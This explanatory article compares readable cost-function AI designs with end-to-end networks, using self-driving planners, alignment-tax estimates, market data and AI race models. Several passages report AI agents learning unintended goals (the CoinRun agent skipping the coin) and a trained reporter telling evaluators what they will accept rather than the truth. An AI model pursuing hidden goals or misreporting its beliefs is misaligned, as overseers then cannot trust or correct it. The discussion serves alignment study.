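# How large a performance penalty inspectable-objective AI designs can bear under competition

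## What is an inspectable-objective design, and where does its performance penalty come from?

An inspectable-objective design is an AI system that chooses actions using a separate objective that people can read and edit. The objective is usually a cost function, a formula that gives each possible plan or outcome a number, with lower numbers being better. Another part of the system, the planner, searches through the possible plans and selects the one with the best score. An end-to-end system is instead one trained network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, that maps inputs to actions with no separate readable objective. In a car, for example, it turns camera images into steering and braking commands. A hybrid design combines a learned system with an explicit planner, scorer or checker.

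The distinction matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because anyone can read a cost function before the machine is switched on. Customers mostly care how well the machine works. If the readable design works less well, it carries a performance penalty, which is the amount by which it does worse at its task than the best available rival at the same cost. That penalty is one part of the alignment tax, which is everything extra spent or given up to make a system aligned. Self-driving cars show most clearly where the penalty comes from, since engineers have built them both ways.

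### A choice among three trajectories

Suppose a delivery van blocks half the lane ahead. The planner rates three candidate trajectories from 0 (best) to 1 (worst) on collision risk, lost progress and discomfort. The ratings are invented. The cost function is 5 × collision risk + 5 × lost progress + 2 × discomfort. The last column shows the effect of doubling only the weight on collision risk.

| Trajectory | Collision risk | Lost progress | Discomfort | Cost, risk weight 5 | Cost, risk weight 10 |
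|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 + 0.0 + 0.6 = **2.6** | 4.0 + 0.0 + 0.6 = 4.6 |
| Slow down, then pass | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.9 | 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = **3.9** |
| Stop and wait | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 + 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 | 0.0 + 4.5 + 0.2 = 4.7 |

The car passes at full speed with the original weight but slows down first with the new one. The engineer can also work out, without driving the car, that it will slow down once the risk weight exceeds 6.5 and will stop and wait once the weight exceeds 14.

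Real objectives look much like this. The weights 5, 5 and 2 come from *NAVSIM* (2024), a public benchmark that scores four-second driving plans. Its score, where higher is better, is a weighted average of progress (5), time-to-collision (5) and comfort (2), multiplied by one term for avoiding collisions and another for staying on the road. An at-fault collision with another road user sets the collision term, and therefore the whole score, to zero. A reader can see from the formula that no amount of progress makes up for such a collision.

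The benchmark took its score from PDM-Closed, a working planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues built for a driving simulator and described in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). PDM-Closed generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, scores the results and takes the best. If even the best proposal leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard instead.

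### Why a trained network offers no such place to edit

People write a formula for an end-to-end system too. It might penalise the network for departing from what a human driver did, or reward it for reaching a destination. But the formula is used only in training, to adjust the network's internal weights. The finished car runs on those weights alone, and no single weight sets how much collision risk counts. If the car passes vans too fast, its engineers have to change the training data or the reward, train the network again, and test whether the car now passes them more slowly.

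*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu et al., 2023) defines an end-to-end system as one in which training can adjust every part, from sensor to plan, at once, and notes that such a system need not be a single black box. Some of the systems it surveys are hybrids that learn a cost function from human driving and then use an ordinary algorithm to pick the lowest-cost trajectory. An engineer can see the cost a hybrid assigns to each trajectory, but often not why it assigns that cost.

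A network can learn a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, which is a problem for alignment. The standard example is an agent playing the video game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent earned 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran competently to the end and missed the coin. The reward was correct and anyone could read it, but it did not describe the goal the agent had learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere in it. This fix changed the training data, and someone had to notice the fault first.

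Further training does not fully replace an earlier goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one shape first and then another. They then offered each agent 276 pairings of objects. Training had not specified how to choose between two objects, but the choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. These are toy agents, but frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) also go through several training stages.

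It is hard to infer an AI agent's goal reliably from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal, and an agent with the wrong goal may behave well as long as doing so serves that goal. In one of their grid worlds, a language model picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to open. This behaviour alone does not show whether the model had a goal of collecting keys or was distracted by one.

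Researchers can now read some goals from inside a network. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information between positions in a text, whose outputs encode the next step a coding model will take. Three tokens before the model began writing that step, a readout from these heads described it correctly at least 90% of the time. However, the steps came from a list in the prompt, so the readout mostly recovered instructions a person had already written. On 39 non-coding tasks where the model had to infer a simple rule from examples, the readout named the rule 36% of the time on average. Removing a goal was harder than reading it. When the researchers blocked the 122 heads' access to the task, the model largely carried on through redundant pathways, and performance dropped sharply only when they blocked 250.

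Language models are usually shaped by training on human feedback and on instructions. This training changes what a model does, but *From Language to Drives* (2026) observes that it does not necessarily produce an explicit representation of purpose that anyone can inspect.

### Four sources of the penalty

An inspectable-objective design can fall behind because information is lost between its modules, its objective omits things people care about, and its search takes time and computation. All of this also takes engineers' effort.

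Part of the penalty comes from dividing the system into modules. A cost function needs named quantities to multiply, so one module has to turn camera images into a list of objects, and the planner can use only what is on the list. In early self-driving systems, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, argues in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Chen and colleagues add that the modules have different objectives: average precision over all objects for a detector, and safety and comfort for the planner. Errors also compound from one stage to the next. Joint training reduces the performance loss because the network learns what each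 object's description should contain. However, the description then becomes a string of learned numbers, which an engineer cannot read as "cyclist, 20 km/h".

The best-known complaint against readable designs is that they omit objectives. CEO Interviews' *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) transcribes a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla. He said his team used to prefer an explicit approach because it was easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values is really difficult". One of his examples is a puddle on a two-way road. A human driver with a clear view steers around it through the empty oncoming lane. A cost function normally penalises entering that lane heavily, so somebody has to decide how unpleasant a puddle is compared with that risk, and at what visibility. Braking is similarly difficult to specify, because braking too early is slow, braking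 too late is uncomfortable, and the right moment shifts with speed. An engineer could write a term for any one of these cases, but there are so many of them, and each new term interacts with the old ones.

Elluswamy proposes learning the trade-offs from human driving. He wrote in a post, reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value". He was speaking for a company that sells such a system, and CoinRun gives reason to doubt that good training data leads to good values. But the NAVSIM formula independently supports his account of the difficulty. It had no term for traffic lights, so a plan that ran a red light through an empty junction lost no points for it. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes the second version, which adds traffic lights, driving direction, lane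 keeping and a further comfort measure.

If an objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about, and limited resources force trade-offs among them, an optimiser keeps gaining by moving resources from the omitted attributes to the included ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective to its limit eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. The proof requires that the feasible states reaching any given level of welfare form a closed and bounded set, and that the neglected attributes can fall far enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions in the same framework under which catastrophic objectives exist even though they include every attribute. Both results concern optimisation without limit. A planner that compares 15 trajectories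 over four seconds has little room to do such damage, but one that searched over business strategies would have much more.

An objective that people can read is easier to repair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can end up better off if they revise the objective at intervals, which requires an objective they can access. Readers can also catch faults by arithmetic. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for training simulated drivers. Without any test drives, they found that seven of the nine they could evaluate gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked.

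Search slows planning. PDM-Closed took 91 milliseconds to produce a plan, while a simple network in the same comparison took 7. When Dauner and colleagues reduced the search by removing the sideways proposals, the planner needed 55 milliseconds, but its driving score fell from 92 to 89. Elluswamy says that branching code also makes the delay unpredictable, which is a problem in a moving car. Learned systems are not always quicker, however. One learned planner in the comparison took 100 milliseconds, and Understanding AI notes that large vision-language models, which reason token by token, can also have long and unpredictable response times.

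Engineering effort counts toward the penalty because the definition compares designs at the same cost, and money spent tuning weights cannot go into data or testing. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight that answered had set up a formula and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. The right weights may also differ between regions with different driving cultures, so the work may need repeating. End-to-end systems instead require effort to collect and filter enormous amounts of driving data. Agarwal (2026), writing for General Motors in *Compound AI*, rates the data needs of modular systems as low and those of end-to-end systems as high. For a company without a large fleet on the road, the inspectable design may be cheaper to build.

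### What a readable objective leaves unread

The formula in the delivery-van example was open to view, but it took the collision risk of 0.4 as an input. In a real car, a perception network produces that number. If the network misses a cyclist, it outputs a risk near zero, and the car drives into the cyclist even though its objective is legible and the sum is correct. Inspecting the cost function will not expose the fault, because the fault is in the network.

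Training the network to report truthfully should work well for distances and speeds, because engineers can check the reports against other sensors. It is less reliable for quantities that nobody can observe directly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest reporter with certainty, even if all the feedback is correct. A system that reports what it believes gets the same feedback in training as one that predicts what its evaluators will accept, and the two behave differently only where the evaluators would be wrong. The theorem rules out certainty, but it leaves open methods that look inside the network. Still, the more an objective depends on terms such as "the patient is better off", the more its meaning depends on an estimator that people cannot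 read.

Whether a hybrid design counts as inspectable-objective depends on which part of it is explicit. Some hybrids add an explicit checker, a separate component that tests a learned system's proposed action against stated limits and can reject it. In the van example, a checker that requires collision risk to stay below 0.3 would block the full-speed pass, but it would neither affect nor explain how the network chooses between slowing down and waiting. Engineers could read the system's limits but not its goal. Agarwal similarly concludes that guardrails make end-to-end driving safer, but that engineers still struggle to see how the system makes its decisions and to validate it. A checker can be well worth having, but it does not turn an end-to-end system into an inspectable-objective one.

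### When the penalty is zero or negative

None of the four sources guarantees a penalty. If a designer can write down everything that matters for a narrow task, the inputs are accurate, and there is time to search, the readable design loses no performance. The penalty can even be negative, because simulating a plan before acting on it catches mistakes that a network trained to imitate would make. PDM-Closed, for example, outscored every learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested in closed loop, where the car's actions change what happens next.

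The test conditions favored the planner. The simulator supplied detailed maps and error-free perception, which removed the losses between modules. The planner's scoring function also closely resembled the one the benchmark used to grade it, so its objective omitted little that the benchmark measured. The result is good evidence that a readable objective need not reduce performance when engineers can write down what the task rewards. It is much weaker evidence about real roads, where the objective may omit things that matter, such as puddles.

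## How is the penalty measured, and how much of it does competition allow?

PDM-Closed lost three points of driving score when its designers cut back its search. A robotaxi company couldn't tell from that number how many riders it would lose. To judge whether it could bear the penalty, the company would have to convert the lost points into money or time and compare the result with what the readable design saves. Alignment researchers have mostly approached this problem through the concept of an alignment tax.

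### From one tax to several

Researchers usually credit the idea of an alignment tax to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and its present use to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes one extreme as no tax, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

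For everything in between, Christiano sees companies and governments accepting the tax or researchers reducing it. One way to reduce it is to advance algorithms that are already easy to align, for example by building a better planner around a readable cost function. The other is to make other algorithms easier to align, which Sen Sharma and colleagues were working on when they read a coding model's next step from its attention heads.

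Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. The performance tax is the loss on some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the researcher time, computing and payments for human feedback that alignment requires. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a trained model into one aligned well enough to release. Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, guessed that aligning InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as developing its predecessor, GPT-3. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of a larger model's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax had also fallen, from about nine months to three, because his team could reuse data and code.

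How much each tax hurts depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes systems that compete on performance, on cost and on date, meaning how soon someone can build them. In one of his scenarios, AI improves itself so rapidly that the first project to reach a threshold wins everything. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. In another, AI agents take over the economy over decades, so the date hardly matters and the designs with the best mix of performance and cost spread. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, but they explain why no single figure for a bearable penalty can hold everywhere. For example, a frontier model that reaches the market a year late might find few buyers, while an equally late robotaxi can still win riders if it is cheap and good.

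### Counting the penalty in computation

Leike also proposes measuring the performance tax as the percentage of extra computation the aligned model needs at inference, when it answers requests, to match the unaligned one. A model that always has to write two answers and keep the better one, a method called best-of-2, uses twice the computation, so it has a 100% tax. He gives 40% for a model that needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, but counting only the extra answers, as in the best-of-2 figure, makes it 30%.

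Measuring the penalty in extra computation is useful because computation has a price, but more computation does not make up for every loss in performance. For example, if a planner's list of objects has no entry for turn signals, searching longer will not add one.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because a company that charges 10% more than its rivals could lose a lot of customers in the long run. Customers who use a model through an API can switch easily. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and spread less widely, though he concedes that the products also differed in other ways.

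*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides better, more recent evidence. It studies usage on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can call hundreds of language models, and estimates a short-run price elasticity just above one. A provider that raises its price by 10% therefore loses roughly 10% of its tokens (the fragments of text by which providers meter usage), and its revenue barely changes, which most companies could survive. But the estimate comes from day-to-day price differences between providers of the same model, and the study could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

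Customers switched models much more over longer periods. The leading model usually led for only a few months, and none of the ten most used models of December 2025 had existed in February 2025. This fits Leike's worry about the long run, although these customers mostly left for newer models, not for a 10% discount.

The same data contain a strong counterexample to a strict 10% limit. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they had only a quarter of the tokens in December 2025. Demirer and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks miss something or buyers care about brand, privacy or support. In both cases, buyers were paying many times the price for models that scored no better. Many buyers also used models weaker than the best available, which scored above 0.7 on an intelligence index,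 while even the model at the 90th percentile of tokens scored about 0.6. Programmers stayed close to the frontier, but people used much weaker models for translation and role-play, so a somewhat weaker design would presumably lose the programmers first.

Leike accepts far larger taxes for AI systems that do alignment research inside a laboratory, because these systems don't have to compete for customers. He considers a tenfold or even hundredfold penalty acceptable, depending on the amount of work. If the work would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises it to 11%. A hundredfold cost would equal the whole budget, so a penalty that large suits a smaller job or one that researchers need to do only once. Delay still matters, because alignment research has to keep pace with capabilities.

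### The break-even penalty

For commercial products, the largest penalty a company can bear depends on how much money the inspectable-objective design saves. Suppose a company can run its robotaxis on either an end-to-end system or an inspectable-objective one. Riders pay a fare of F per mile for the end-to-end ride and value the other ride less by a fraction p, perhaps because the car waits too long behind parked vans. The company has to cut the fare by p × F to keep them.

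It can afford the cut if it saves at least as much elsewhere. One saving is in liability, L per mile. The other is in certification, a fixed cost C that the company spreads over the V miles its cars drive under the certificate. The readable design holds its own as long as

p × F ≤ (L of end-to-end − L of inspectable) + (C of end-to-end − C of inspectable) ÷ V.

The break-even penalty is the value of p that makes the two sides equal, which is the right-hand side divided by F. In an invented example, the fare is $2.00 a mile. The inspectable design has liability costs of 3 cents a mile and certification costs of $5 million, while the end-to-end design has liability costs of 5 cents a mile and certification costs of $20 million.

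| Miles per certificate | Liability saving per mile | Certification saving per mile | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.0¢ | 30.0¢ | 16% |
| 100 million | 2.0¢ | 15.0¢ | 8.5% |
| 1 billion | 2.0¢ | 1.5¢ | 1.75% |
| 10 billion | 2.0¢ | 0.15¢ | 1.1% |

The certification saving is $15 million however far the cars drive, so the saving per mile shrinks as the fleet's total mileage grows. The liability saving recurs with every mile and covers a penalty of 1% at any mileage. With both savings, a design with Leike's 10% penalty would break even at about 83 million miles. The certification saving therefore helps readable designs more in small markets than in mass markets. The 1% figure assumes that courts and insurers charge readable designs less, which they may not do.

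The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that both designs drive the same number of miles. If the inspectable fleet drives 100 million miles while its end-to-end rival drives a billion, certification costs the inspectable fleet 5 cents a mile and its rival only 2. That 3-cent disadvantage outweighs the 2-cent saving in liability, so the break-even penalty becomes −0.5%, meaning the inspectable car would have to perform slightly better than its rival. Cheaper certification helps an inspectable design in a small market, but it may not make up for having a much smaller fleet than a rival in a large one.

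Frequent re-approval raises the certification cost per mile. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year but pays the full certification cost ten times a year, after each major software update, belongs in the 100-million row.

The penalty p is a loss of value to riders, which may not correspond to a loss of benchmark points. Riders might not notice a five-point drop. But if the drop takes the form of extra crashes, it also raises liability costs, which reduces the savings meant to offset the penalty. The fare is also only a proxy for value. A rider who would have paid $2.50 loses 25 cents from a 10% penalty, so savings of 17 cents cover a penalty of only 6.8% for that rider.

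### When buyers differ

Taken literally, the break-even rule implies that every rider stays at a penalty of 8.4% and leaves at 8.6%. Actual buyers vary, and economists usually handle the variation with a discrete-choice model. The simplest common one is the logit, which *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) includes among the workhorse models for predicting market shares from product characteristics. With two products, the share of the inspectable design is

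1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × d)),

where d is its remaining disadvantage in dollars per mile after any fare cut, and β measures how strongly riders respond to a dollar. The table applies this to a 10% penalty, worth 20 cents a mile, with the savings from the robotaxi example.

| Savings passed on to riders | Remaining disadvantage | Share if β = 1 | Share if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20¢ | 45% | 12% |
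| 17¢ (100 million miles) | 3¢ | 49% | 43% |
| 3.5¢ (1 billion miles) | 16.5¢ | 46% | 16% |

At a $2.00 fare and equal shares, β equals the price elasticity. The β = 1 column therefore resembles the short-run estimate for language models, and the design keeps almost half the riders there at a penalty far above break-even. The β = 10 column resembles a market where riders treat the two services as nearly interchangeable. In that market, the design becomes a niche product unless its savings cover most of the loss. How well the design competes thus depends at least as much on how interchangeable buyers find the products as on the size of the penalty.

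Observed market shares may not show which column applies. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* tested richer versions of the logit on simulated markets and found that they matched the shares better but estimated price elasticities no more accurately.

### From extra compute to months of lag

Developers of general-purpose AI can sometimes make up for lost performance with more training computation. If a readable design needs k times as much computation to match a rival design, its developer can pay for the extra computation now or wait until it is affordable.

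The length of the wait depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. If it grows g-fold each year, it grows by a factor of g^(t/12) in t months. The readable design reaches today's frontier when that factor equals k, which gives

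t = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g.

Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best guess in Epoch's article on software progress is a further tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two gives g = 50, and anything from 10 to 250 is plausible.

Other estimates mostly fall in that range. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and conservatively rounds the result down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at fivefold and in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold, a combined 10- to 30-fold. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts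 software progress alone at 16- to 60-fold. It measures how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, which is what matters to a developer trying to catch up.

| Compute multiplier k | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 50 | Lag if g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 months | 0.3 months | 0.2 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
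| 100 | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |

A 10% compute penalty delays the readable model by about a week or two, and needing twice the compute delays it by less than four months. Faster progress shortens the delay, but it does not make the readable model any better when a buyer compares it with its rival, because the compute gap is still a factor of k.

The conversion also assumes that k stays constant as models grow, but it may not. Epoch's article describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute for the same result at a small training scale, and 26 times as much at thirty times that scale. If a readable design fell behind in the same way, the formula with g = 50 would put it under six months behind at first and ten months behind once training compute had grown thirtyfold,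 which takes about two years at the current rate. A design can stay competitive with a fixed penalty if it scales as well as its rival, but it will eventually lose if it scales worse, even if the penalty looks small in a first test.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach a given capability, equivalent to about a year at g = 50. A very efficient developer could therefore use a readable design with a tenfold penalty and still beat some end-to-end rivals. But it could do even better with an end-to-end design, so the differences between developers do not remove the incentive to abandon readable designs.

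### Do models that lag still find users?

Open-weight models are a natural comparison because people use them even though they trail the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases had trailed by roughly two to six months at launch.

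Other measures give similar lags. Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks.

Inverting the formula converts these lags into compute multipliers. With g = 50, Kimi's lag of 93 days corresponds to a design that needs 2.7 times as much compute, and Ergo's lag of 177 days to one that needs 6.7 times as much. Over the plausible range of g, the multipliers run from 1.8 to 4.1 for Kimi and from 3.1 to nearly 15 for Ergo.

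Open-weight models are widely used. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which businesses send requests to many AI models. Open-weight models handled 11% of the gateway's tokens in April 2026 and 29% in June (Vercel, *AI Gateway Production Index*, 2026). Their share rose to 36% in July (Vercel, *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*) and 56% in August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

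Open-weight models earned a much smaller share of spending through the gateway than of tokens, under 4% in June and nearly 9% in July. Those shares imply that an average open-weight token cost around 90% less than a closed one in June and about 82% less in July. The pattern was similar on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when closed models took close to 80% of tokens and nearly 96% of revenue, according to a study by Nagle and Yue that MIT Sloan summarises. Neither service represents the whole market. Nagle points out that OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch between models and are therefore more willing to try open ones.

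The discount does not always have to be so large. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September trailed the closed leader by three index points and cost 60% as much.

Buyers might not tolerate the same lag in an inspectable-objective design. Open-weight models are cheap partly because many companies host the same weights and undercut one another, and users can run them privately or modify them. An inspectable-objective design with a three-month lag might cost as much as the leader, or more if its planner needs extra computation for every answer. Buyers clearly accept a lag of three to six months when the price falls by half or more, but there is much less evidence that they would accept it at the same price.

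### Races between developers

If developers expect whoever first builds very capable AI to take most of the gains, they may find a lag unacceptable even when their customers would tolerate it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends it. Each team has a capability c between 0 and a maximum μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety cancels one unit of capability. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out everyone's gains. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team values a rival's victory as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

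When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up would rather lose than win with safety below (1 − e) times the leader's, because it values the leader's safer victory more. The leader therefore only has to match the score the runner-up would get at that safety level. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain safety of 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 if enmity is 1.

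Safety works like a performance penalty here, so a leader can bear a penalty in proportion to its lead. Leads shrink as more teams compete. If μ is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five.

These bleak figures depend on the assumptions that safety always reduces speed and that losers get little. A readable design with no performance penalty would avoid the trade-off, and sharing the prize would ease it. Bova and colleagues study a clause that commits the winner to donate part of its windfall. If teams pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves, and the leader can maintain twice as much safety.

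*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when the price of compute changes. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is p = B × X_p^β, where X_p is the compute spent on it. The odds of avoiding disaster are s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ), where X_s is the compute spent on safety. The exponent θ represents the size of the safety tax, which is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

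Multiplying both kinds of spending by a factor m multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by m^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all spending lowers those odds by 29% when θ is 2 and raises them by 19% when θ is 0.5. With identical developers, more expensive compute therefore makes the race safer only when θ exceeds α/β. Cheaper compute has the opposite effect, and chip performance per dollar has been growing by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Whether that growth makes the race safer depends on whether a readable design gets harder to keep safe as it becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well.

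Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk. The result for large subsidies holds only if the prize is fixed, because a developer that valued performance for its own sake would keep spending on it even without rivals. The researchers checked these claims numerically for many sets of parameters but did not prove them.

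There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired more than 300 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

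Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported. Players took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The effect in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis and is fragile. After both sides had played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to the unsafe option. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last move was unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

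The opponent's last move predicted players' choices much more consistently. Players were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had. If companies behave similarly, one firm's decision to abandon readable designs would make its rivals more likely to abandon them too. But players in a short game with private setbacks are in a very different position from companies that share the risk of a catastrophe.

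*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a shared catastrophe and separates three reasons for a lab to hurry. The lab prefers earlier gains to later ones (discounting), bears only part of the danger its speed creates (the hazard externality), and wants to beat its rivals to the prize (the contest). In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

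The contest explains most of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. At the racing pace, each extra month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Discounting and the externality together would lead labs to reject a month's delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the wish to win must account for the rest. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap if full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and 69% if it carries a 25% risk. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest explains 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in the second.

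Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their compute to capability research, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that share the other two motives don't explain. Gan did not estimate any of these values from the behaviour of real labs. If the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that half share. The model also leaves customers out of the labs' payoffs, so it isolates the incentive to develop faster and does not predict which products people will buy.

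Within those limits, a restriction on speed reduces risk much more in Gan's model if it binds every lab than if one lab slows down alone. If only one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow part of the way. A lab that adopted a slower readable design alone would be in much the same position, unless the design also made its own systems safer in a way the model leaves out. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the labs race as fast under the accord as before, because it does not change the rewards for speed.

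## How large is the penalty in self-driving benchmarks?

Self-driving researchers have measured the performance penalty unusually directly, because they can test a readable planner and a trained network in the same simulated traffic and score both with the same formula. In 2023 a readable planner beat the best learned one by about 20 points out of 100, but learned planners have since closed most of that gap. Which kind scores higher now depends on the traffic around the car, the choice of scenarios and the quality of the car's perception.

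### Open loop, closed loop and the nuPlan score

In an open-loop test, researchers replay a recorded drive without letting the planner control the car. At each moment, they measure how far the planner's proposed path lies from the path the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the planner does control the car, so a small error changes the situation it faces a moment later.

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a benchmark that offers both kinds of test. Its scenes come from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In the non-reactive closed-loop test, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In the reactive version, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and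 its distance to the vehicle in front. Every planner receives a detailed map and an accurate list of nearby objects. Because the learned planners on nuPlan start from that list instead of camera images, they are not complete end-to-end systems. Like those systems, however, they choose a path without a separate readable objective.

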